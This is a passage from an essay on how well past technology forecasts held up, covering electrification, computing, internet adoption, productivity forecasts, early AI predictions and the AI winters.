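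Forecasts of social effects had mixed results. Writers expected electricity to shorten the working day, end drudgery and bring equality, but Gooday concludes that electrification brought none of these utopian futures. Edison's forecast for housework was less extreme. The Thomas A. Edison Papers' *Edison's Speculations on the Future* quotes his 1912 prediction that the housewife would become "rather a domestic engineer than a domestic laborer". Electric appliances took over much of the heavy work, but housework did not disappear.

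No one appears to have scored a representative sample of electricity forecasts, so these cases cannot give a base rate. Gooday explicitly declines to score forecasts for accuracy, and chose his examples to show how engineers borrowed from fiction. The *Baltimore Sun* article covered only editors of electrical journals, who had good reason to be enthusiastic. People who expected electricity to matter little had less reason to write about it, so this collection probably contains too few forecasts that underestimated it.

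### Why factories gained so late

The slow spread of electricity is much better documented than the forecasts. Paul David's 1990 article *The Dynamo and the Computer* made it famous among economists by using it to explain why computers had not yet raised measured productivity. In 1899, electric light had reached 3% of American homes, and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power that drove factory machinery. Both figures took about two more decades to reach roughly 50%.

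Electric motors' share of factory drive then rose from 25% in 1909 to 53% in 1919 and 78% in 1929, according to Devine. Homes did not reach a similar level until 1940, when the U.S. Census Bureau found electric light in 78.7% of them. Nearly all city homes had it by then, but many rural ones did not, and more than a fifth of all homes still used kerosene or gasoline lamps, according to IEEE REACH (2018), an engineering history programme for schools.

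Factory owners had good reasons to wait, and Devine shows what they were by following the machinery through four arrangements:

1. **Line shafts.** In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long steel shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Belts connected the shafts to the machines, which therefore had to stand in rows beneath them. All the shafts turned all day, even if only a few machines were in use, and friction wasted between a third and three quarters of the engine's power. A broken shaft could stop a whole room.
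2. **Electric line shafts.** From the 1880s some owners replaced the steam engine with a motor and kept everything else. At one Connecticut textile mill, a single motor drove 1,200 looms. The owner could now buy power from a distant waterfall, but the factory worked as before.
3. **Group drive.** In the 1890s factories began to divide their machines into groups, each with a short shaft and its own motor. General Electric's plant in Schenectady had 43 motors across perhaps 40 workshops. Workers could switch off a group that was not in use, and a breakdown stopped only that group.
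4. **Unit drive.** Finally, each machine got its own motor, and the shafts disappeared. Owners could now place machines in the order in which the work passed through them. Cranes could move freely overhead, skylights could replace the tangle of belts, and an owner could extend the building without rehanging shafts.

The early steps saved too little to justify scrapping a working factory. Group drive typically cut coal use by 20–25%, but fuel made up only about 0.5–3% of the cost of production. Even at the top of both ranges, the saving was under 1% of total cost:

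0.25 × 0.03 = 0.0075, or 0.75%

The large gains came from rearranging production. In 1901 Francis Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarised manufacturers' reports that electric drive often raised output by 20–30% or more with the same floor space, machinery and workers. These reports came from firms that had already chosen electric drive and were willing to discuss it at technical meetings, so they probably overstate the gain at an average factory. But they show that engineers knew about the main benefit about twenty years before it appeared in national statistics.

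To get that benefit, owners needed equipment that did not yet exist or was still expensive. Unit drive required five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive, because an individual motor had to handle its machine's maximum load, while a shared motor only had to handle the average load of its group. Machine tools also needed redesigning. In 1904 an engineer called for a complete redesign around the motor, but a 1928 textbook still described only a trend in that direction.

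Electricity supply was another obstacle. The share of factories' electric motor capacity that ran on power bought from utilities rose from 36% in 1909 to 57% in 1919, as the utilities' large steam turbines made power cheaper. Small manufacturers could not afford their own power plants, so the utilities made electric drive possible for many of them.

David and Wright attribute the slow adoption before the 1920s largely to the fact that it did not pay to replace serviceable plants built for steam or water power. Multi-storey factories suited line shafts, since belts could carry power between floors, but unit drive worked best in a single-storey building with the machines laid out in sequence. Many owners could get its full advantages only by building a new factory, and the strong investment of the 1920s gave them the opportunity. A few never switched, and one shoe factory in Maine used an electric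 line shaft until 1962.

### The productivity surge of the 1920s

Total factor productivity, which measures output relative to the labour and capital used to produce it, grew by less than 1% a year in American manufacturing for about three decades before 1919, then by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. David and Wright found that growth accelerated in 13 of 14 major groups of industries, which suggests a common cause rather than unrelated inventions that happened to coincide.

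In Devine's figures, output per hour worked rose by 12% between 1909 and 1919 and by 72% in the following decade. Output per unit of capital fell by more than half between 1879 and 1919, then rose by 52% in the next ten years. That rise is consistent with factories improving their layouts, which lets the same machines and buildings produce more goods.

In 1919, an economist could reasonably have concluded that electricity's effect on productivity had plateaued. Electric motors already supplied more than half of the power used to drive factory machinery, 36 years after their probable first use in manufacturing. Productivity growth was still poor, but it picked up within a decade.

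Electricity did not cause the whole surge. David linked about half of it to the growth of electric motor capacity, but this is a statistical association. Labour also became more expensive as war and then legislation ended mass immigration from Europe. By the early 1920s, industrial wages were 50–70% higher relative to general prices than they had been ten years earlier. This gave employers a reason to reorganise work, which electric power let them do in a new way.

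Britain is a partial test of how much electricity could do alone. After the First World War, British factories adopted electric power faster than American ones had, and they had caught up by the end of the 1930s. But total factor productivity in British manufacturing grew by only 1.9% a year between 1924 and 1937, up from 0.6% before the war. Lost export markets and an overvalued pound held Britain back in the 1920s, and David and Wright also point to weaker technical education. A forecaster who knew how far electricity would spread could therefore still have been wrong about its effect by more than a factor of two.

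### Is electricity a good guide to other technologies?

A reasonable objection to the comparison is that electricity needed power stations, wires and new buildings, while a technology that runs on equipment people already own does not. Much of the delay came from those needs. Old factories lasted for decades, and cheap power from utilities became widespread only after about 1914. A technology without these obstacles should spread faster and show its effects sooner.

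The usual reply is that reorganising work is itself slow. David and Wright argue that firms had to change how they defined and structured tasks and products, and that such changes are prone to delay. In the early 1890s most engineers still saw electricity as a convenient way to carry power to a factory. They then debated for decades how to use it inside one, and in 1926 a General Electric engineer still found it hard to say whether group or unit drive was better without knowing all the operating conditions. *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, published in the newsletter fasterplease, applies the argument to AI and adds that spending on learning and new equipment can make productivity growth look worse at first.

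The reply gives reason to expect some delay, but not one of forty years. Some American manufacturers who put up new buildings in the 1890s designed them around group drive straight away, which suggests that old buildings held owners back more than old habits did. Britain's rapid catch-up also suggests that firms reorganise faster once others have worked out how.

The history of electricity cannot show that a technology with little effect so far will have a large one later. That inference would be survivorship bias, since a technology that never raised productivity could have looked much the same after thirty years. David and Wright were similarly cautious about computers in 1999. They thought electricity was a fair reason not to be disappointed yet, but not a reason to predict that a productivity surge must come.

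## Forecasts about computers and the internet and what happened

The good record of computing forecasts, such as the 80% of Kahn and Wiener's that Albright found to be correct, comes mainly from predictions about what machines would do. Forecasters were less accurate about how many people would buy the machines and how the machines would affect jobs and growth. Their forecasts on these questions were sometimes too high and sometimes too low.

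### Moore's prediction and the predictions of its end

In April 1965 Gordon Moore, head of research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, published a short magazine article called *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*. He had only about six years of data, over which the number of components on the most economical chip had roughly doubled each year. He predicted that the doubling would continue for ten more years, taking the number from about 60 to 65,000. By his own later count, the industry achieved nine of the ten doublings. He also predicted home computers and portable personal communications equipment, but gave no dates for them.

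In 1975 Moore predicted that growth in the number of components on a chip would slow to one doubling every two years by about 1980. Actual growth has been slightly slower. Nvidia's Blackwell processor of 2024 has about 104 billion transistors on each of its two pieces of silicon, which is around 21 doublings in the 49 years since 1975, or one every two years and four months.

Engineers repeatedly predicted that Moore's law was about to end. In the 1980s many expected printing circuits with light to fail once features shrank to about a micrometre. In 1999 Paul Packan of Intel warned in *Science* that the industry had no known solutions to several problems it would soon meet. The obstacles were real, but other engineers found ways around them. In 2022 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, declared Moore's law dead, yet his company's next generation of chips still had more transistors. Huang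 was complaining mainly about price. Moore had described chips that got cheaper per component as well as denser, so whether the trend has ended depends on which of the two is measured.

A closely related trend, the rise in processor clock speeds, stopped after decades. Around 2000, Intel expected its Pentium 4 design to reach 10 gigahertz eventually, but heat limited it to 3.8. A forecast that extended both trends from 2000 would have been roughly right about transistors but far too high on clock speed.

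### The automation alarm of 1964–66

In March 1964 a group that included the chemist Linus Pauling and the economist Gunnar Myrdal sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum, *The Triple Revolution*. One of the revolutions was "cybernation", the combination of computers with self-regulating machines. The group argued that cybernation would give the economy almost unlimited productive capacity while needing less and less human labour. It concluded that people could then no longer rely on jobs for income, so the government should guarantee everyone an adequate income as a right.

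Johnson appointed a National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress later that year. Its report, *Technology and the American Economy* (1966), concluded that technology "eliminates jobs, not work". The commission blamed the high unemployment of the preceding years on weak demand. It calculated that output per hour in the private economy had grown by about 3.2% a year since 1947, up from 2% in the decades before, though growth had sped up much less outside farming. Productivity was rising faster than before, but not as dramatically as the memorandum described.

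The commission was right about jobs. Unemployment stood at 5.4% in the month of the memorandum, averaged 3.8% in 1966 and fell to 3.5% in 1969. Civilian employment rose from about 69 million in 1964 to about 137 million in 2000. This is not a clean test, because a tax cut and the Vietnam War both raised demand in the 1960s. But higher demand did create enough jobs, contrary to the memorandum's argument that it no longer would.

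The commission also erred in thinking that a sharp break in the continuity of technical progress was unlikely over the next ten years. Productivity growth fell by almost half from 1974. The two sides had argued over whether change was speeding up a little or a lot, and neither had prepared anyone for a slowdown.

### Low market forecasts and false quotations

In the early 1980s the telephone company AT&T asked the consultants McKinsey how many mobile phones would be in use by 2000. According to The Economist's *Cutting the Cord* (1999), McKinsey cited heavy handsets, short battery life, patchy coverage and very high call charges, and put the total market at about 900,000. The United States alone passed 900,000 subscribers in 1987 and had about 109 million at the end of 2000. AT&T spent more than $11 billion in 1994 to re-enter the mobile business through an acquisition.

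The consultants' study does not appear to be public, and accounts of it differ. The Economist gives the estimate as a global figure, while most later versions give it as a US figure. Either way, the forecast was too low by a factor of at least 120. The reasons The Economist reports all accurately described the phones of the time. McKinsey erred by forecasting adoption over nearly two decades as if capability and price would hardly change.

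Other famous underpredictions are weaker evidence. Thomas Watson, the head of IBM, supposedly said in 1943 that there was a world market for about five computers, but nobody has found a source for the quote. IBM traces the story to his son, who told shareholders in 1953 that salesmen had visited 20 companies expecting five orders for the 701 computer and had come back with 18. That forecast covered only one sales trip and was too low by a factor of 3.6.

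Ken Olsen, the founder of the computer maker Digital Equipment, apparently said in 1977 that no individual had any reason to have a computer at home. He later explained that he meant a central computer that would run the house, and his own family had a computer terminal. In a better example, from Britain, the physicist Douglas Hartree told Vivian Bowden, who was trying to sell computers around 1950, that three machines could do all the calculations the country would ever need. But this account relies on Bowden's recollection, which he published about twenty years later.

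Collections of such quotations give a distorted record even when the quotations are genuine. Christopher Cerf and Victor Navasky's *The Experts Speak* (1984), which includes the five-computers line, gathers confident statements that turned out to be wrong. If 100 experts each dismiss a different new product and 90 of the products fail, a book of this kind will print only the ten mistaken dismissals, and readers may conclude that sceptics are usually wrong. It would leave out sceptics who doubted Iridium, a satellite telephone company that hoped for half a million customers by the end of 1999 but filed for bankruptcy that August with about 20,000. Collections of failed promises, such as flying cars, have the opposite bias. Neither kind can supply a base rate, because both leave out the correct forecasts.

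### The internet in the 1990s

Sceptics of the internet made some clear predictions. In *Newsweek* in February 1995, the astronomer Clifford Stoll wrote that no online database would replace the daily newspaper, and he mocked the idea of shopping online. That December, Robert Metcalfe, a co-inventor of the Ethernet networking standard, predicted in *InfoWorld* that the internet would "catastrophically collapse" in 1996. The internet did not collapse, and in 1997 Metcalfe blended and consumed his column in front of a conference audience.

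Stoll had good evidence about the internet of 1995, which was hard to search and had no trusted way to pay. Like McKinsey, he treated temporary defects as lasting ones. Still, his doubts about online shopping held up for several years. Online sales were about 1% of American retail sales in 2000 and about 16% in 2024.

The economist Paul Krugman wrote in *Red Herring* in 1998 that the internet's growth would slow drastically, and that by 2005 or so it would be clear that its effect on the economy had been "no greater than the fax machine's". Krugman has since said that he was trying to be provocative. The first prediction was wrong, since the share of American adults online rose from about half in 2000 to more than two thirds in 2005. The second was exaggerated, but the productivity boom that people credited to computers did end around 2005.

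Enthusiasts made larger errors about speed. In the late 1990s the telecommunications company WorldCom and then the US Department of Commerce repeated a claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, or growing more than twelvefold each year. Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko, of AT&T's research laboratories, found in *The Size and Growth Rate of the Internet* (1998) that traffic was roughly doubling each year. By then, telecommunications companies had begun laying cable for the faster rate. WorldCom went bankrupt in 2002 after an accounting fraud. The Nasdaq share index fell 78% from its peak in March 2000 and took fifteen years to recover.

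Most of the grander claims had no date or number. *A Retrospective Look at the U.S. Productivity Growth Resurgence* (Jorgenson, Ho and Stiroh, 2007) quotes *Business Week* calling information technology "transcendent" in 1997 and the writer Kevin Kelly promising a "tectonic upheaval" in 1998. It also quotes a much more careful forecast by Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, who said in 1996 that computers and telecommunications would certainly raise productivity in the twenty-first century, and quite possibly before the twentieth was over. Unlike most professional forecasters, he was right about the 1990s.

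### The productivity paradox

The economist Robert Solow wrote in the *New York Times Book Review* of 12 July 1987 that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". American output per hour worked had grown by 2.8% a year in the 25 years before 1974, according to CBO (2023), a review by the Congressional Budget Office of its own forecasts. It then grew by only about 1.5% a year until the mid-1990s.

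Economists offered several explanations. David thought the gains from computers were delayed, as those from the dynamo had been. Others suspected that the statistics missed part of output, especially in services, although Martin Baily and Robert Gordon calculated in 1988 that growing measurement error explained only a small part of the slowdown. A third group saw no paradox, because computers were still a very small share of the country's capital and could not have contributed much. In 1993 Krugman considered and rejected the idea of a delay, and worried that productivity growth might fall further.

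Productivity growth rose, averaging more than 3% a year for nearly a decade from 1997. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) attributes the acceleration to faster technological progress, especially in information technology, and to heavy business investment in the new equipment. Forecasters were slow to recognize the change. In early 1997, both the CBO and the president's Council of Economic Advisers expected productivity to grow by 1.2% a year over the long run. Edge, Laubach and Williams (2004), in *Learning and Shifts in Long-Run Productivity Growth*, collected such forecasts year by year and found that they changed little until 1999 and jumped in 2000. By January 2001, the CBO had raised its forecast to 2.7%.

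Bad data caused part of the delay. Jorgenson and colleagues recount that the first official estimate of 1996 productivity growth was 0.8%. Statisticians raised it to 1.9% a year later and to 2.7% by 2007. The figures available to forecasters in early 1997 did not yet show the acceleration.

Even perfect data would have left a problem, because productivity growth varies from year to year by about as much as the long-run rate shifted. Edge and colleagues found that a simple rule closely reproduced the professionals' forecasts:

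new estimate = old estimate + 0.115 × (latest year's growth − old estimate)

Suppose the old estimate is 1.2% and growth comes in at 3%. The rule gives a new estimate of 1.2 + 0.115 × 1.8, or about 1.4%. If growth stays at 3%, the estimate takes almost six years to rise halfway to 3%. The actual forecasts rose faster in the late 1990s, partly because statisticians were also revising earlier years upwards. A forecaster who reacted more strongly to new data would have recognized the change in trend sooner, but would also have reported many changes that never happened.

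The same slowness had caused the opposite error in the 1970s, when the Council of Economic Advisers took nine years to lower its estimate from 2.8% to 1.5%. It caused that error again after about 2004. In early 2005, the administration described recent productivity growth as "torrid" in *Analytical Perspectives*, a volume of the US budget, and expected growth to slow but stay strong for the next decade. The professionals surveyed in the Philadelphia Fed's *A Rebound Is Expected in the First Quarter* (2006) agreed. Jorgenson and colleagues wrote in 2007 that hindsight had proved the technology optimists right, and that they saw little evidence that the slow growth of the 1970s and 1980s would return.

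Productivity growth averaged 1.4% a year from 2006 to 2022. The US Social Security actuaries came closest, assuming 1.6% over the long run. A chart from the mid-2000s, *Recent Productivity Growth Stronger Than SSA Projects for Next 75 Years*, compared their assumption with the much faster growth of the preceding years.

| Forecast of annual productivity growth | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
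| Council of Economic Advisers, 1970 | 2.8% | About 1.5%, 1974 to mid-1990s |
| CBO, 1997, next ten years | 1.2% | Over 3%, 1997–2005 |
| Professional forecasters, 2006, next ten years | 2.4% | 1.4%, 2006–2022 |
| Jorgenson and colleagues, 2007, next ten years | 2.5% | 1.4%, 2006–2022 |
| Social Security actuaries, mid-2000s, next 75 years | 1.6% | 1.4%, 2006–2022 |

The comparisons are approximate because the forecasts cover slightly different parts of the economy and the periods do not match exactly, but these differences are too small to explain the misses.

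### Late but large, or large for only a decade?

Some economists think the effects of computers arrived late, as those of electric motors did, and that more should follow as firms reorganise. David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, saw signs that information and communications technology would bring a phase of faster growth. Gordon disagrees, arguing most fully in *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016) that computers and the internet transformed office work and retailing once, mostly between the mid-1990s and 2004, and that growth then returned to its ordinary slow pace.

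The first reading implies that fast growth will last or come back, and the second implies that it won't. Gordon has the better case on growth rates up to 2022. The 1.4% rate after 2005 is almost the same as the 1.5% rate before the boom, even though smartphones, cloud computing and online shopping spread after 2005. Only nine of the 49 years from 1974 to 2022 belong to the fast period. In a later Cato Institute volume, Jorgenson and Ho, writing with Jon Samuels, also described the years since the mid-2000s as a return to slow growth.

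Gordon also made a good short-range forecast. He complained in Fortune (2014) that forecasters "universally" expected GDP growth to rise from 2.1% to between 3.0% and 3.5% within two or three years, and argued that weak productivity would prevent it. Growth averaged about 2.4% from 2015 to 2017. But he had not predicted the start of the slowdown. Edge and colleagues show that he raised his estimate of trend productivity growth from 1.85% in 1999 to 2.5% in 2003, just before the boom ended.

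Supporters of the first reading can point out that productivity kept growing fast for several years after investment in information technology collapsed in 2000, as one would expect if firms were still learning to use equipment they had already bought. They can also blame the later slowdown on something other than technology. CEPR (2015), the Center for Economic and Policy Research in Washington, compared the CBO's expectations of a decade earlier with its later estimates and found that weak investment had lowered the potential growth of business output by 0.37 percentage points a year. Growth in total factor productivity, the part closest to technology, was only 0.17 points lower than expected, at 1.33% a year instead of 1.50%. However, CBO dates the slowdown to 2006, before the recession began, so the recession cannot be the whole explanation.

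The boom also left a lasting gain. Nine years of growth at 3% instead of 1.5% raise output per hour by about 14%:

(1.03 / 1.015)^9 ≈ 1.14

American workers still produce more per hour because of computing, even though productivity growth has slowed. Computing therefore did not reach an effect plateau, but a forecaster who assumed the boom's growth rate was permanent would have been wrong within ten years.

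### Which way the forecasts erred

The clearest repeated error in forecasts of computer capability was to expect too little progress. Engineers who knew the obstacles best kept predicting that chip density would stop rising, but its growth only slowed. Clock speed is a counterexample, because forecasts of it were too high. No one has counted how many hardware forecasts erred in each direction.

Adoption forecasts erred in both directions. McKinsey and Stoll expected too little over the long run because they assumed the product's defects would persist. The companies that laid cable for traffic to grow twelvefold a year expected too much within two or three years. These cases fit Amara's law, but they are famous cases of technologies that succeeded. Iridium does not fit the law, because the customers it expected never came.

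Official forecasts of economic growth show no strong bias in either direction. CBO reports that its five-year forecasts of output growth were too high by an average of 0.2 percentage points, while the typical error, whether high or low, was 0.8 points. It tended to expect too little growth in the 1980s and 1990s and has tended to expect too much since 2000. Productivity forecasters mostly extended the recent trend, so their forecasts held up until the trend changed and were then wrong for years. The one large overprediction about jobs, in 1964, came from people who expected a break with the past.

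The CBO now includes AI in its forecasts as a modest influence. In January 2026, it listed generative AI adoption among the factors supporting growth in 2027 and 2028, and projected that the economy would grow by 1.8% a year (CBO 2026). Its record suggests that such a forecast will be about right unless the growth trend is changing, in which case the CBO may take several years to recognise the change.

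## Forecasts made in earlier waves of AI

Forecasts of AI have been much less accurate than forecasts of computer hardware. In the 1950s and 1960s some leading researchers expected human-level AI within about twenty years, and funders have since lost patience with the field twice. Sceptics also made large errors, usually by predicting that machines would not do a particular thing for a century, or ever.

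### The founders' predictions

In 1957 Herbert Simon, an AI pioneer who later won the Nobel prize in economics, gave a talk that he had written with his colleague Allen Newell. The talk made four predictions for the next ten years, and a journal published it in 1958. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints the predictions.

| Prediction for 1967 | Outcome |
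|---|---|
| A computer will be the world chess champion | Thirty years late: IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in a 1997 match |
| A computer will discover and prove an important new theorem | Arguably 29 years late: in 1996 a program proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem open since the 1930s |
| A computer will write music that critics value | Late, with no clear date: by the 1990s a program by the composer David Cope could imitate Bach well enough to fool audiences |
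| Most theories in psychology will be programs, or statements about programs | Has not happened |

In the email exchange *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), Simon still called the predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again. That description is fair only if the deadline is ignored, since computers eventually did three of the four things predicted, but chess took 40 years instead of ten.

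Simon also wrote in 1960 that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". People often date this forecast to 1965, when he reprinted it in a book. Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, thinks the quotation makes the forecast sound more extreme than it was, because Simon went on to say that people would keep a comparative advantage in some manual work, problem solving and face-to-face services.

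This defence works for Simon's forecast of economic effects but not for his forecast of capability. Even if machines could do every job better than people, people would still have a comparative advantage in the jobs where the machines' lead was smallest. Thomas Haigh, a historian of computing, quotes Simon as expecting that in much less than 25 years machines could replace "any and all human functions in organizations". Simon made a dramatic forecast about capability and a fairly moderate one about jobs, and only the forecast about capability was clearly wrong.

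Marvin Minsky, who led AI research at MIT, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. In a more famous prediction, *Life* magazine quoted him in 1970 as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying this, and the article is unreliable in other ways. It calls Alan Turing "Ronald" and claims that a robot that could barely travel down a straight corridor could explore the Moon for months. The 1967 prediction is safer to score, and it had failed by the late 1990s.

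Forecast dates also moved later as time passed. In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that machines would be improving their own designs explosively by 1978. By 1970 he had pushed his central date back sixteen years, expecting an "ultraintelligent machine" around 1994, give or take ten years.

### How widely researchers shared the optimism

Muehlhauser went back to the original sources to find out how typical these predictions were. He concluded that the optimism was real and peaked between 1956 and 1973, but that people commonly exaggerate it. Most early AI publications contained nothing about how fast the field would reach human-level AI. Muehlhauser suggests that doubters may have had less reason to write about timelines, in which case the surviving quotations make the field look more confident than it was.

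Some prominent researchers were cautious in print. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, said in 1961 that tasks such as translation and pattern recognition might need a different type of computer, in which many components performed a function together. The computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider expected people and computers to think in partnership before machines took over, and wrote in 1960 that this period might last 10 years or 500. In 1958 the mathematician Richard Bellman, quoted by Gigerenzer and Goldstein, called it irresponsible to say that machines think, learn and create without defining those words.

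The best evidence is a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field. In that poll, 27% expected computers to show adult human-level intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% later than that. No system had met that description by 1992, or by 2022, when the 50-year limit passed. Simon and Minsky were therefore well outside the mainstream, as Muehlhauser suspected, but more than half of their colleagues also expected human-level AI too soon.

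### The Lighthill report and the first funding collapse

American funding for machine translation had already dried up after the ALPAC report of 1966. In Britain, the Science Research Council commissioned the applied mathematician James Lighthill to review AI research. The *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) contains his review and comments from four other scientists. Lighthill supported work on industrial automation and on the brain, but opposed trying to join the two in a general science of machine intelligence. The British government then ended support for AI research at all but two universities.

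The US Congress limited the Defense Department's research agency, later called DARPA, to funding research with direct military uses. This hurt the few leading laboratories that had depended on its open-ended grants. Many accounts call the years from 1974 to 1980 the first "AI winter".

Haigh disputes this in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, a 2023 column in Communications of the ACM. Membership of the ACM's AI group rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in mid-1978, much faster than ACM membership as a whole. Haigh also notes that the council commissioned Lighthill specifically to justify withdrawing funding from one controversial laboratory in Edinburgh. It is unclear how far Lighthill's report influenced funders abroad.

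His figures show that the field kept attracting people, but they don't measure money or results. Daniel Crevier wrote in his history of AI, which Muehlhauser quotes, that the intelligent machine "seemed no closer" at the end of the 1970s than at the end of the 1960s. The first winter is best described as a collapse of British funding and tighter funding for elite American laboratories, during which the research community grew but did not reach its most ambitious goal.

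### Expert systems and the second collapse

Commercial interest revived around 1980 with expert systems. Engineers interviewed a specialist, such as a doctor, and turned the specialist's knowledge into a few hundred rules, which a program applied to new cases. The best-known system, XCON, worked out the components needed for each computer order at Digital Equipment. The company claimed that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year. The AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988.

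In 1981 Japan announced the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers. Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford professor who co-founded three AI companies, warned that Japan would overtake the United States in computing unless the US government invested massively. The American, British and European governments responded with their own programmes. The Fifth Generation project ended in the 1990s without reaching its original goals, and Japan did not overtake the United States.

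When DARPA began its Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983, its planners assumed that existing methods for expert systems, language and vision would be ready for large-scale use once hardware improved. Some of the programme's work on speech recognition went well, but DARPA abandoned its main test case, a self-driving military vehicle, at the end of 1987.

Haigh explains in *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (2024) why companies lost interest in expert systems. The systems were supposed to make scarce experts less necessary, but companies had to hire new experts to maintain them. By 1989 Digital Equipment employed 59 technical staff to maintain its systems. Few other firms could afford that, and most of the market for the software disappeared. The market for specialized computers that ran Lisp, the main AI programming language, had already collapsed in 1987. Relational databases, which also began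 as a disputed idea and reached the market at about the same time, became standard in business.

Experts had seen that the AI boom of the 1980s could collapse. At a 1984 conference, Drew McDermott of Yale described a worst case in which, by 1989, the US Strategic Computing program and Japan's Fifth Generation project had failed, start-ups had closed, and researchers were renaming their projects to avoid the term AI. He called this unlikely, but much of it happened.

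The failed forecasts of the 1980s were mostly about how many firms would find narrow systems worth paying for. Researchers were making hardly any forecasts of human-level AI, so the second collapse did not test them. Muehlhauser found only three published dates for human-level AI between 1971 and 1992, all based on trends in computing power.

### Counting the winters

The usual count is two AI winters. Wikipedia's *AI winter* dates them to 1974–1980 and 1987–1993, and lists nine smaller episodes, most of which overlap with one of the two. Haigh accepts only the later winter, and says it lasted two decades. Counting the end of machine translation funding separately would give three winters.

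| Episode | What collapsed | What continued |
|---|---|---|
| Machine translation, from 1966 | US research funding | Research abroad and some military use |
| First winter, 1974–80 | British funding at most universities; open-ended US military grants | Growth of the field; early expert systems; progress in computer chess |
| Second winter, 1987–93 | Expert-system and Lisp machine companies; much of Strategic Computing | Speech recognition; neural networks; progress in computer chess |

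It is reasonable to count two broad setbacks for AI between 1956 and 2020, if a setback means a loss of funding and customers. There is no documented general halt in the progress of its capabilities. Chess gives the clearest evidence because programs played people throughout the period. The best program of 1967 was an average club player, a program won a game against an international master in 1978, another beat a grandmaster in 1988, and Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997. Researchers also kept developing neural networks, the basis of today's AI, through the second AI winter, often under names such as "machine learning". In *Between the Booms*, Haigh argues that AI became more interesting after people stopped caring about it.

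Nobody had a general measure of AI capability during the earlier waves of AI, so a slowdown could have gone unrecorded. Some methods certainly stalled. Expert systems stayed narrow, and Crevier's remark about the 1970s suggests little progress towards general intelligence. The evidence is too weak to count every AI winter as a capability plateau, but the case for counting none relies heavily on chess and a few other tasks.

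### The dataset of AI dates

The largest collection of early dates for human-level AI comes from Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*. Researchers searched the literature from 1950 on and found 257 AI predictions, of which 95 gave a date. Armstrong reduced each date to a single year, using the midpoint of any range.

Experts' predicted dates often differed by fifty years, but 34 of the 95 predictions (36%) put human-level AI between 16 and 25 years after the prediction. The 15 predictions that had already failed by 2012 showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala found no support for another popular theory, that people predict AI just before their own deaths. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

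They also reported that experts' predictions looked just like non-experts'. This was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced it to a spreadsheet column that recorded how a prediction was justified, including whether it rested on "expert authority", and which the two had apparently read as recording who was an expert. Several people, including Ray Kurzweil and I. J. Good, were in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made the error, and Armstrong supplied new figures:

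| Group | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers on artificial general intelligence (AGI) | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The samples are small, but clustering is strongest among people who specialized in general AI. Nine years after Grace's correction, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) still repeated the original finding that expert and non-expert predictions are indistinguishable.

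AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* contains 65 predictions after duplicates and survey summaries were removed. Predictions from before and after 2000 looked similarly far ahead, except that all six made before 1980 fell below the overall median of 30 years. This would happen by chance only about 1.6% of the time (½⁶). People who volunteered public predictions also tended to give earlier dates than similar people in surveys, by about a decade.

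Even the cleaned collection is narrow. Muehlhauser found that 46 of its 65 forecasts came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists from the 1990s, and one blogger's interviews in 2011–12. He therefore advises against drawing strong conclusions from patterns in the collection. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) still cites a persistent bias towards dates 15 to 25 years away and attributes the finding to early expert surveys, though the data are mostly individual public statements.

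Always putting AI twenty years away is not necessarily irrational either. Suppose someone thinks that AI has a 3.4% chance of arriving in any given year, whatever has happened so far. The chance that it has not arrived after 20 years is:

(1 − 0.034)^20 ≈ 0.50

A forecaster who thinks AI has the same chance of arriving each year, if it has not arrived already, could consistently give a median of twenty years in 1957, 1977 and 1997. In 1957, that estimate implied only about a one-in-eight chance that AI would still not have arrived by 2017. Its absence in 2017 is therefore evidence against the estimate, but falls well short of refuting it.

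### What sceptics said machines would not do

Critics of AI have an equally embarrassing list of failures. The most quotable ones concern games and language.

| Claim | Made | Fell |
|---|---|---|
| Kasparov: no computer will beat a grandmaster before 2000 | January 1988 | November 1988 |
| Douglas Hofstadter, cognitive scientist: a program that can beat anyone at chess will have general intelligence | 1979 | 1997 |
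| Piet Hut, astrophysicist: computers may need a hundred years or more to beat people at Go | 1997 | 2016, when Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol |
| Rémi Coulom, Go programmer: beating a top professional may take ten years | 2014 | 2016 |
| Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, translation researcher: no imaginable program could tell that "pen" means a playpen in "the box was in the pen" | 1960 | Around 2020, with large language models |
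| Hector Levesque, computer scientist: working out what a pronoun refers to in carefully chosen sentences will defeat statistical tricks | 2011 | 2019, when language models reached about 90% |

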